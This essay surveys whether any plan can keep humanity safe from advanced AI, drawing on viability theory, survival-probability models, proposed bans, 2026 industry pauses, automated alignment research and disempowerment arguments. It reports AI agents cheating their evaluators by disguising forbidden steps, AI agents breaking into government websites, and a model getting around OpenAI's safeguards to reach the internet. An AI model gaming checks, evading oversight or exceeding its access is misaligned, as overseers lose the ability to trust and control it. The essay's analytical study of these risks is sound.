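In world A, the best chance of survival once preparation is complete is 0.98. One year earlier it is 0.995 × 0.98, or about 0.975, and ten years earlier it is 0.995¹⁰ × 0.98, or about 0.932. Going ahead at once gives 0.80, so people should prepare.

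In world B, preparing gives 0.98¹⁰ × 0.98, or about 0.801, and going ahead gives 0.95. Preparing is more dangerous there, perhaps because some other threat is high while people wait. The recursion also covers situations that a good plan would never reach. If people in world B had mistakenly prepared for eight years, they should still stop and go ahead, because finishing the preparation would give them 0.941. After nine years they should finish, because that would give them 0.960.

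### One plan for every world

In each of the example's two worlds, some plan is safe at level 0.9, but neither going ahead nor preparing is safe at that level in both. So the claim that every world has a safe plan is weaker than the claim that one plan is safe in every world. The weaker claim is enough for people who know which world they are in, because they can pick the plan that fits, but people who don't know need the stronger one.

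*Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* (2017) uses the stronger order in its definition, with the strategy chosen before the scenario. A state belongs to the *robust viability kernel* if a single strategy can keep the system within bounds in every scenario under consideration.

If an assessor thinks the two worlds are equally likely, the average chance of survival is 87.5% for going ahead and 86.6% for preparing. Going ahead reaches an average of 90% only if the probability of world A is at most one third, and preparing does so only if it is at least about 76%. If the assessor's probability falls between those figures, neither plan is safe at level 0.9 on that assessment. People could choose between the plans by tossing a weighted coin, but even the best weighting guarantees only about an 87% chance of survival in both worlds.

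Whether a plan safe at level 0.9 exists here therefore depends on whose probabilities count. Such a plan exists under the chances that hold in the actual world, whichever world that is, but not under the probabilities of someone who thinks the worlds are equally likely. Two people could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether such a plan exists until they settled which probabilities to use.

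Now suppose people have a free and reliable test of which world is real. They can prepare if the result is A and go ahead if it is B. This plan gives 93.2% in world A and 95.0% in world B, an average of 94.1% at even odds, so it is safe at level 0.9 in both. The test makes a safe plan possible without changing any of the dangers, because people can now make their decision depend on which world is real.

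The plan still meets the 90% survival target in both worlds if the test gives the right answer 76% of the time in each. The test can also take two years, provided that people use the time to start preparing. Survival then stays at 93.2% in world A and falls to 91.2% in world B. A three-year test lowers survival in world B to 89.4%, which is below the target. These figures assume that the test is harmless, which would be false if people could learn how dangerous the technology is only by building it.

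The answer also depends on the level demanded. At level 0.8, either fixed plan is good enough in both worlds, so the test is unnecessary. At level 0.95, world A has no safe plan, even for people who know they live there. At level 0.94, the tested plan passes on average if the two worlds are equally likely, but it fails in world A. So anyone who claims that a safe path exists needs to state both the level and whether the plan must reach it in every world or only on average.

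### Exhibiting a plan, or proving that there must be one

A short proof shows that one of the two fixed plans is safe at level 0.9 by the chances of the actual world. The world is either A or B. If it is A, preparing is safe at that level, and if it is B, going ahead is. The proof is valid, but it doesn't help someone choose between the plans. Mathematicians call this kind of proof *non-constructive* because it establishes that something exists without identifying it. A *constructive* proof identifies the plan and checks that it works.

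A constructive proof that a safe path exists over an unlimited future can be short. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) uses a *viability domain*, a set of states within the bounds such that from each one, some action leads to a state in the set. Every viability domain lies inside the kernel. Finding one that contains today's state proves that a safe path exists, because people can always choose an action that keeps them in the set. Checking that a set is a viability domain requires examining only one step from each of its states, without knowing the rest of the kernel.

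The same source also gives a way to prove that no safe path exists. The method is to compute the set of states from which the system can stay within bounds for k steps. This set contains the whole kernel, because a system that can stay within bounds for ever can do so for k steps. If the current state is outside the set, no plan can keep the system safe for ever. The set shrinks or stays the same as k increases, so a larger k may rule out states that a smaller k did not.

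A similar method works when chance plays a part. We give each state a score between 0 and 1, with 0 for catastrophe, and show that under the proposed plan the expected score never falls from one step to the next. The starting state's score is then a lower bound on the chance of surviving forever, because no score exceeds 1 and catastrophe scores 0, so the expected score at any date can't exceed the chance of surviving until then. In world A, a score of 0.932 at the start, rising each year to 0.98 and then to 1 on success, proves that preparing is safe at level 0.93. A critic can check the scores without knowing how anyone found them.

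Other existence proofs show that there is a safe state without identifying it. *The method of characteristics revisited* contains a theorem about systems that move continuously within a closed and bounded set of states. If, for every length of time, some starting state allows the system to stay in the set at least that long, then some starting state allows it to stay for ever. Otherwise, there is a longest time that any starting state allows. The theorem gives no way to find the state that allows the system to stay for ever, and it might not be the one people are in.

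The theorem's conclusion can also fail when its conditions aren't met. Suppose the first state in an endless list survives for one year, the second for two years, and so on. For any length of time, some state lasts that long, but none lasts for ever. So even if someone showed that humanity could survive for a thousand years, or a million, under ever more elaborate plans, they would need a further argument to show that one plan works for ever.

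Computers can find approximate kernels for small models. Kittel and colleagues mapped the regions for a model of climate and economy with three variables: carbon in the atmosphere, economic output, and knowledge about renewable energy. Aubin and Frankowska report that algorithms for finding kernels already ran on personal computers in 1995, but only in a few dimensions. Adding variables quickly makes the grid too large. With 100 values for each variable, three variables give a million combinations and ten give 10²⁰. A useful model of a world with advanced AI would probably need many more than ten, and somebody would have to supply the probabilities. A clever argument for a viability domain can avoid the grid, but it still depends on correctly describing how actions change the state.

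### When more than one party steers

In Heitzig and colleagues' picture, a single crew rows the boat in whatever direction it chooses. The recursion also assumes a single decision-maker, who takes the maximum at every step. The result is the best that people could do if they acted together, which may be much better than what they will do as rivals.

*Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) applies viability theory to a lake and a neighbouring farm. The bounds require the lake to stay healthy and the farming to remain sustainable. The viability kernel is the set of states from which some course satisfies both requirements forever. From some states outside it, even the most severe control fails one or the other. But even inside the kernel, farmers and lake users won't necessarily follow a course that satisfies both, because each group may do better for a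 time by taking another.

Two companies can have a joint plan that is safe at level 0.9 even if neither has such a plan on its own. Suppose both live in world A, and the first to go ahead settles the outcome for everybody. If both prepare for ten years, the chance of survival is 93.2%. If one is committed to preparing, but at the start of each year there is a 10% chance that the other goes ahead unprepared, the chance of survival falls to 83.7%. If the other goes ahead immediately, it is 80%.

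The careful company could treat its rival as part of its surroundings and look for a plan that is safe whatever the rival does, but it can't guarantee more than 80% this way. The rival also reacts to what it expects others to do, so the 10% may rise or fall with the careful company's own conduct. Even if the pair has a safe plan, showing that the pair will be safe requires showing why both companies would keep to the plan for ten years, for instance because each can check on the other and neither expects to gain by breaking it.

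## Which safe paths have been proposed, and where could each fail?

It is easy to write a plan that keeps two invented companies safe for ten years, but proposals for the real world have to cope with many companies, several governments and AI systems whose limits nobody knows. Each proposal works only if certain assumptions about the technology or the people who would carry it out are true.

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne sort the proposed paths using a two-premise argument for doom: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false. Scientific barriers may stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity may ban the research. If neither happens, powerful systems may have goals that leave people unharmed, or people may reliably detect and disable the dangerous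 ones.

"Survival" here means lasting only a few thousand years. Cappelen and colleagues count a future as doom if people can no longer make meaningful choices, but not if AI governs and leaves people free in their private lives. Sienicki and Sienicki would probably call that kind of AI rule permanent disempowerment, so catastrophe under their wider definition is more likely than doom.

### Multiplying the chances of failure

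Cappelen and colleagues compare the four stories to four weighted coins. Humanity tosses them in turn and survives at the first head. Let s₁ be the chance that technical barriers save humanity, s₂ the chance that a ban does so if there are no such barriers, and so on. Then

P(doom) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × (1 − s₃) × (1 − s₄).

They work through several sets of invented chances:

| Assessor | Technical barriers | Ban | Harmless goals | Detection | Doom |
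|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

The optimist thinks each story is nine times as likely to succeed as the pessimist does, and their estimates of the chance of doom differ by a factor of 6,561. Cappelen and colleagues also consider someone who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance of success, and they calculate that person's estimate of the chance of doom as between 24% and 81%. The 24% appears to be an error, since 0.75⁴, the chance that all four stories fail, is about 32%.

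They think the strong optimist's figures are unreasonable and that the probability of doom is at least 5%. If barriers or a ban had an 80% chance of saving humanity, keeping doom below 5% would require harmless goals and detection together to work in more than 75% of the cases where barriers and a ban failed. For a 99% chance of survival, each of the four stories would need a 68% chance of working after all the earlier ones had failed, assuming this chance was the same for each.

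Ignoring that last condition can make the result far too optimistic. Imagine that the world is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that each story fails 10% of the time in the easy world and 90% in the hard one. Each story then fails half the time on average, and multiplying the averages for all four gives a 6% chance of doom. But all four fail together 0.01% of the time in the easy world and 66% in the hard one, so the correct figure is the average of those two, or about 33%. If the first story fails, the world is probably hard, so the second fails 82% of the time. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when several safeguards fail at once for the same reason. Very rapid progress in AI could be such a cause, because it would leave less time to agree on a ban, study the systems' goals and build monitors.

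Several routes to survival can also work in combination. The mathematician Häggström, in *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, divides the routes into a technical obstacle, an alignment problem that turns out to be easy, and a moratorium, but he warns that these categories overlap. For example, a technical obstacle might only delay superintelligence until 2070, and researchers might use those decades to solve an alignment problem of medium difficulty. Survival would then depend on both the delay and the alignment work.

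### If AI stops improving

In the first story, AI never becomes very powerful. This requires almost no action from anyone, and if it is true, nearly every plan is safe from powerful AI. Häggström points out that exponential growth nearly always levels off eventually, although he sees no strong reason to expect it soon. Cappelen and colleagues add other reasons for hope. Intelligence may be a set of abilities that don't add up to one quantity, larger language models may never learn to plan, and developers may run out of text written by humans.

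The barrier has to hold for thousands of years, but a shortage of data might delay AI by only decades, during which somebody could invent a method that needs less data. The barrier also has to stop progress before AI becomes dangerous. Millions of systems no smarter than people could threaten humanity if they controlled much of the economy and the world's weapons, and a terrorist group could misuse a system well short of superintelligence.

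Recent evidence shows no sign of a barrier to AI progress. METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up, mostly because of AI. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes an example of AI doing research. In October 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos 5 had designed quantum circuits for eight computational tasks, using feedback from an automated evaluator and no human input between rounds. Some of the designs improved on published circuits by a factor of ten or more. These are Anthropic's claims about its own product, and they don't rule out a plateau in 2030. But anyone who relies on a plateau has to assume there is a barrier that today's systems haven't reached.

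### If humanity bans the research

A ban could forbid only systems more powerful than today's, all machine learning, or even programming languages. The mildest version would give up the least, but lawyers and engineers would have to agree on where to draw the line. Any ban would require governments to accept that the danger is real, to value safety above the profits and military power that AI promises, and to trust each other to comply. Cappelen and colleagues add that delay makes a ban harder, because people come to depend on AI in their work and private lives.

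They see three ways governments might adopt a ban. Public debate might persuade them, as it helped to end chattel slavery. AI systems might themselves argue for a ban. Or an accident might frighten everybody into one. Small accidents are likely but change few minds. Cars, for example, kill more than a million people a year, and no country has banned them. An accident big enough to persuade everybody is unlikely, and it could itself be the catastrophe that a ban is meant to prevent.

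Cappelen and colleagues therefore consider whether preventing a smaller disaster could allow a larger one. Suppose that in 2030 a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city. No ban follows, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity. Without the device, the loss of the city might have led to a ban in time. They recommend preparing to turn any accident or near miss into support for a ban, but they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

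#### Caps on computing power

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) explains how a ban could work in practice. He wants to prohibit superintelligence and keep companies away from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. Systems with only one or two of these properties could continue as tools, such as a chess program that is highly capable but narrow, or a modest personal assistant that is general but not very capable.

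He proposes two hard limits. No AI system could use more than 10²⁷ elementary calculations in total, which was more than any system had used by March 2025, and none could run at more than 10²⁰ calculations a second. Developers of systems with all three dangerous properties would be liable for harm even if nobody could show they were at fault. Regulators would also issue licences, and at the top level would require quantitative safety guarantees before development began.

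Inspectors could enforce the limits because AI needs specialised chips. One firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch them, and another, TSMC, makes most of the chips. An inspector can check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a coded message, since no signal travels faster than light. Other features built into the chips could restrict which chips connect to each other, or stop a system from running unless a regulator keeps renewing its permit.

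For this plan to work, the United States and China must each decide that they don't want superintelligence, and computing power must remain a good guide to what a system can do. Aguirre admits that the second condition will weaken with time. He cites research in which the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most advanced systems improved at the same rate, one that needs 10²⁷ calculations today would need only about 10²⁵ in five years. Regulators would have to lower the limit almost a hundredfold to keep the same system out of reach, and the limit would then cover more and more ordinary equipment. Aguirre accepts that his plan is mainly a way to gain time.

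#### A bar of twenty years

*A Narrow Path* proposes a plan to prevent extinction by AI for at least 20 years. In the first phase, countries pass laws that stop anyone from building superintelligence. In the second, they create international institutions that can survive rivalry between states and catch rogue developers. Only then do scientists develop transformative AI that people can control. Aguirre says he would support this plan too, but he thinks it needs even more political will than his own, because it would channel all frontier development through a single international body.

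The blogger starship006 (2024) lists the conditions that the first phase has to meet. No AI may improve other AI, break out of its environment, be "unbounded", or reach superhuman level at general tasks. The blogger objected in October 2024 that these conditions were burdensome and that the measures behind them would be unpopular. The first condition is much more burdensome now because AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, so companies would have to give up a method that works rather than, as in 2024, mostly a future possibility.

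A twenty-year ban is short compared with the thousands of years that Cappelen and colleagues have in mind. Like any pause, it raises the chance of survival only if people use the time to reduce the risk of the next step by more than the risk that waiting adds.

Governments could also prepare for a ban without imposing one, by creating the ability to slow or stop AI development in case stronger evidence of danger appears. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls this "building the brakes." Like the plan that starts by testing which world is real, it can suit more than one world. It fails if that ability isn't ready before the evidence arrives, or if the evidence arrives only after the damage is permanent.

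Häggström argues that people who oppose a moratorium are implicitly betting on a technical obstacle or easy alignment, and that they should say how confident they are. The demand is reasonable, but his inference is a little hasty. Someone could expect neither and still oppose a moratorium because it would bind careful developers and leave reckless ones free. Häggström also has no patience with people who call a moratorium impossible, because the belief is partly self-fulfilling. But people can think a moratorium is unlikely without being fatalistic, and any honest calculation has to include an estimate of its chances.

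### What companies and governments did in 2026

In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This illustrates the collective problem, because a company that took the risk seriously enough to make the promise decided that it couldn't keep it alone.

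Amodei then tried to persuade the others to join him. In his essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump described it as self-policing, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

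UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that by 30 November Amodei was calling for a law that would require companies to assess risks before each new training run, before using a model internally and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test the models, and a regulator could forbid the release of a dangerous one. The article's Chinese edition, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, describes the proposals that would most directly affect the pace of development. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors, and a regulator could make the wait much longer. The law could also cap the computing power used to make AI more capable, or forbid companies to train and deploy models at a given level of capability without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers the second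 option and would let the authorities set the thresholds.

Because of its own delay, Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are due to follow. Amodei says he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied in January. Smaller research projects continue during the delay and will make up part of the lost time.

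These steps count against the claim that no company will ever slow down unless its rivals do. Anthropic chose on its own to delay training, and OpenAI says that its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. But the delay is at least six weeks, and *A Narrow Path* proposes about 20 years. The incidents of 2026 were also a mild test of the idea that accidents lead to bans. UA.News reports that AI agents from the two companies broke into American and Australian government websites and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Pauses and essays followed, but there was no ban.

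Competition law is another obstacle. If rivals agree among themselves to slow down, a court might treat them as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether joint action would be legal. Critics also suspect Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulation slowly and out of public view, whereas the public is watching this debate and distrusts the industry. Even if Congress passed a law, it wouldn't bind China. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

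### If powerful AI leaves people unharmed

The third story requires only that powerful systems have no goal that gives them a reason to destroy humanity. They don't have to be morally perfect, or even to like people. A system whose only goals concern obscure mathematics might meet this condition.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that even indifference is likely. Almost any goal requires energy and materials that people also want, and a system may resist human control because control gets in the way of its work. Indifference also wouldn't last, because if a company built a superintelligence that promptly left for space, its engineers would try to build one that stayed and made money. Häggström is slightly more hopeful, mainly because the question is so difficult that everyone may be confused about it. He also mentions a route through moral philosophy, which requires four things to be true: an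 objective morality exists, any sufficiently intelligent being can know it, knowing it compels that being to act on it, and that morality favours humans.

In some of the happier versions of this story, AI takes over the Earth and leaves people a kind of wildlife refuge. By the wider test, that would still count as permanent disempowerment.

#### Handing alignment research to AI

Many researchers hope that AI will do much of the alignment work itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested part of this plan in August. They used agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods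 and reading one another's results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the agents were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

Three to five tests measured each kind of behaviour. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method had closed:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1. The overall score is the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each test, so a method that closes half the gap on two tests and none of it on the other scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it one third. This stops agents from doing well by improving on the easy tests alone. A separate check disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

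For all ten kinds of behaviour, the leading method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These ideas covered seven of the ten kinds, and in all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

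The comparison favors the agents because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat it as a direct contest. The experiment does show that agents can search quickly and cheaply when they have a trustworthy test of success.

A smaller experiment comes closer to the plan that companies have in mind, in which each model helps to align a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8. Using about 2,400 training examples, it brought Opus's score on an automated behavioural audit to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The same audit had also guided Sonnet's work, so the 65% may be too high. Opus was also only slightly more capable than Sonnet,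 scoring 158 against 156 on an index of general capability.

Aguirre thinks this approach can't work, and offers an analogy in which a fern charms a first-grader into looking after it. The child writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes some for a third-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Every handover may seem to go well, yet the company will serve the fern only as far as its bosses happen to care about ferns. The analogy assumes that nobody can check whether a handover has preserved the goal, which is the point in dispute. But even if each handover is likely to succeed, the risk of failure accumulates. If each of 20 handovers has a 99% chance of success and no later model can repair a failure, the chance that all succeed is 82%. To reach 99% overall, each would need a 99.95% chance of success.

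A monitor and a follow-up review caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, an agent imitated the format of a test or disguised a forbidden step to get it past the reviewer. Chen and colleagues reported none of the resulting methods as successes. However, the 2.4% counts only detected cheating, and these agents weren't trying very hard to hide it.

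The larger gap in the evidence is failures that nobody has a test for. Chen and colleagues cite a warning from Aleksandr Bowkis and others that automated researchers may be dangerous where success depends on human judgement, because people may overlook the AI's mistakes. Some failures may also appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days. Each experiment would then take far longer than 30 minutes, and alignment could keep improving but still fall behind capability.

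### If people can catch dangerous systems

In the last story, some powerful systems do have the goal of harming people, but monitors notice in time and operators shut them down. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November relies heavily on this idea. UA.News reports that a company would have to show reliable safeguards before moving to each higher level of capability, starting with proof that people can see and understand what a model is doing. To measure the levels, OpenAI suggests *perplexity*, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate it differently, so their results are hard to compare. The proposal also doesn't specify what should happen to a company that breaks the rules.

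Cappelen and colleagues object that every safeguard has a weak point. A human supervisor can miss a warning, and an off-switch can fail. AI might improve the safeguards as fast as it increases the danger, but they expect the balance to fluctuate, with periods when a new ability is ahead of the tools for controlling it. They argue that over thousands of years, enough such periods would make destruction likely. That follows only if the risk per period doesn't shrink fast enough, and they don't rule out that people could learn enough from each period to make it shrink that fast.

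They also think that success would undermine itself, because developers will make systems more powerful while they remain safe, and may accept slightly less control in return for much greater ability. OpenAI's levels are meant to prevent this by letting a company go further only after its safeguards have caught up. The model that got around OpenAI's safeguards in September shows both the promise and the weakness of this approach, because OpenAI halted much of its work in response, but only after the model had reached the internet. That late response was good enough for that model, but might not be for one that could copy itself elsewhere within minutes.

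### What a detailed story can show

The most detailed recent proposal combines several of these stories. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July essay by six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen. They would spread the arrival of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, and fear that it might otherwise take only one year. According to the blog post *Introducing Plan A*, they tell the story year by year up to 2040 and add more than a dozen supplements on how to carry out the plan. In this scenario, America makes only good choices, while every other country behaves as it normally would, including trying to thwart America when that serves its interests.

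A story like this can counter the claim that no safe path is possible. If it contains no mistake, no known fact about physics, computing or politics rules out the course it describes, and a critic has to identify the step that would fail. Cappelen and colleagues note that people often dismiss stories of destruction as speculative without asking whether they have better grounds for expecting survival. Writing down the survival story lets readers scrutinize its assumptions too.

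A story about a safe path doesn't show that the path is likely. Suppose the story needs one good decision a year for 14 years, and each has a 90% chance of going well if the earlier ones did. The chance that all 14 go well is then only about 23%. Adding detail may make a story more convincing, but it can only lower the probability that events will follow it exactly. A low probability for one path isn't evidence that no safe plan exists, because a plan also covers other paths, such as one where people make a bad choice in the sixth year and still recover.

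## Do competition and selection rule out every safe path?

A good plan can recover from bad choices, but several writers argue that no plan can withstand competition and selection forever. Competition rewards companies and states that hand more work to machines, and selection favours machines that keep themselves going. If these pressures never ease, the yearly risk might never fall fast enough for the sum over all years to stay finite, and then no plan would be safe at any level over an unlimited future.

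The claim that competition and selection rule out every safe path applies to every plan open to people, including plans under which nobody builds advanced AI. The arguments for it usually cover only futures in which AI development continues, and they depend on premises that evidence could overturn.

### Machinery that maintains itself

The philosopher Forrest Landry holds that AI able to maintain itself would eventually kill everyone, even if its makers gave it good aims. Remmelt Ellen, whom he mentored, has presented the argument in forum posts under the name *substrate-needs convergence* (a substrate is the material that a thing consists of). Ellen also helped to edit *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary whose writer takes no side. The argument runs roughly like this:

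1. AI that can run mines, chemical plants and chip factories without people is a population of parts that produce their own replacements.
2. The parts change over time through learning, wear and redesign.
3. Variants whose effects on their surroundings help them to last and multiply become more common, whatever anyone intended.
4. Hardware and living bodies need different conditions.
5. No control system can detect and correct all the harmful effects, and the ones it misses build up.
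6. The surroundings therefore drift towards what suits hardware, until people can no longer live in them.

This could happen even if no machine wanted anything. Landry thinks the process would take less than 500 years, because machines would start with ready-made software and factories, and could reproduce in months. Those reasons suggest it would be fast, but the 500-year figure doesn't follow from them.

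Ellen doesn't think greater intelligence would solve the problem. A rat is far cleverer than *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite, but the parasite can still alter the rat's brain so that it loses its fear of the smell of cats. A cat then eats the rat, and the parasite reproduces in the cat.

The fourth premise is weaker than it looks. Ellen points out that chips tolerate a much wider range of temperatures than bodies do, but that doesn't mean chips need heat, and data centres spend a lot of money on cooling. Competition for land and energy is a better reason to expect conflict.

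The argument depends most on its fifth premise. Ellen accepts that control is always incomplete and that what matters is whether people can get enough of it. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without tracking individual air molecules. Suppose, with invented figures, that machinery shifts living conditions by one unit a year, that people can tolerate a total shift of 50, and that monitors undo a tenth of the accumulated shift every year. The total then levels off at 10 units, even though the monitors leave nine tenths of it in place each year. But if 5% of each year's shift is never detected, that part keeps growing, and the total passes 50 after about 810 years.

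So Landry's argument requires harm that nobody can detect or undo before it becomes lethal. Ellen gives two reasons to expect such harm. First, small effects can set off feedback that grows too fast to correct. Second, monitors that remove the variants they detect leave the others to multiply, much as an antibiotic leaves resistant bacteria behind. In the comments on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a reader objects that a superintelligence should find it easier than people do to control its own systems, and that the argument fails if it can control them. Someone replies that this disputes the size of the control problem rather than its existence. That seems right, and it makes Landry's premise an empirical one.

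Researchers could test part of Landry's argument by letting self-copying programs evolve on isolated computers while monitors remove the harmful variants. If undetected harm kept growing however good the monitors became, the argument would be stronger, though software can't show what mines and factories would do. Even if the whole argument is correct, it doesn't rule out plans in which people never build self-sufficient machinery, which is the approach Ellen favours.

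### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control while the machines still depend on them and do what their users ask. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make six claims, which in short form are:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
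3. AI that replaces people weakens both kinds of influence.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful results, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. Economies, states and cultures affect one another, so a failure in one can spread.
6. People may end up unable to command resources or influence events, and this may be permanent.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of economic output, and about 60% of output pays for labour. Businesses supply what ordinary people want because those people have money, which most of them get by doing work that somebody needs. Governments also depend on people, because productive citizens pay taxes and soldiers and police can refuse orders. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies and served by automated police might be in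 a similar position.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that having the state share out the profits from AI would not solve the problem, because people would come to depend on the state for income just as it stopped depending on them for revenue. People might stay rich for a long time and still lose their say in what happens, or they might eventually be unable to afford land and energy that machines use more profitably.

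Competition makes it hard to opt out. Suppose that firms without human oversight start with 1% of the economy and grow by 10% a year, while the others grow by 3%. The firms without oversight then make up half the economy after about 70 years, even if no other firm ever changes its methods. A levy that cut their growth to 3% would hold them at 1%, so a policy only has to remove these firms' advantage, not abolish them. But if one country imposes the levy and another doesn't, the second country can outgrow the first in the same way.

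*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind and points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A technical barrier or an enforced ban would break the chain at the third claim. Kulveit and colleagues also think that people can still intervene, although they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so. The lack of a plan today doesn't show that no safe path exists. Their argument is a stronger objection to the idea that aligning each AI system with its user would be enough, because every system could follow its instructions while people as a whole lost influence.

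Most of their claims can be tested by measurement. They propose tracking AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the amount AI spends without supervision, and how well democratic processes still influence policy. If labour's share of income collapsed and voters could still change policy as easily as before, that would be evidence against the second claim. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can outlast the dependence that helped create them. This is only a partial test, because Norway still needs human officials, soldiers and workers.

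### A black ball in the urn

Safe institutions might still not survive the wrong invention. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. An argument for doom based on this picture would have three premises:

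1. Technological development continues.
2. It eventually provides capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely under the *semi-anarchic default condition*.
3. Civilisation doesn't sufficiently leave that condition.

The default condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law. Nobody has a dependable way to solve global coordination problems. And people's motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

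In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make one. Secrecy would have failed sooner or later, and governments might have had to confiscate glass and watch everybody. Many cities are destroyed even in his optimistic version.

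Bostrom claims only that devastation will become extremely likely if technology keeps advancing and the default condition persists. He calls this an open question and says that it doesn't imply doom. He counts as devastation the death of at least 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global output for over a decade, either of which is well short of existential catastrophe. As a comment on the forum post *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out, he thinks mass surveillance would be necessary if one malicious use of a biotechnology could start a pandemic that killed billions, though he is often misread as thinking it necessary whatever happens.

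In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that superintelligence might quickly find cheap "recipes for ruin" that people would otherwise have taken centuries to discover, if they discovered them at all. Aligning one system wouldn't prevent this if somebody else could build or alter another. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that it cost a few hundred dollars to retrain an openly available model to give far more help with pandemic agents. Nielsen also argues that much alignment research speeds up progress towards dangerous capabilities without making the world less vulnerable to them.

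He also gives a more hopeful example. Scientists were working towards mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of the normal ones. Some now fear that immune systems would fail to recognise such organisms, and many of the researchers involved published a warning and gave up the work. This suggests that people can sometimes recognise a black ball before they draw it, though it is easier to give up research driven by curiosity than a large industry.

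Evidence about the second premise is hard to get. Nobody would be alive to record human extinction, so humanity's survival so far is weak evidence that no invention could cause it. The absence of lesser devastation is more informative, because survivors would remember such an event. Searching for a black ball directly would be reckless, but governments can safely measure their defences, for example by checking how many dangerous orders DNA suppliers catch and how soon a vaccine becomes available after a new virus appears.

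### Does safety work make the fall worse?

Better defences might seem good whatever the urn contains, but Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that they could make matters worse. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Without it she will soon fall and break a few bones. With it she will climb higher, and the fall may kill her. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

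1. A safety failure is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

If the premises hold, people shouldn't make AI safer. The three philosophers present this argument as a puzzle and ask readers to find the faulty premise. They define a failure as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, a threshold far below an existential catastrophe.

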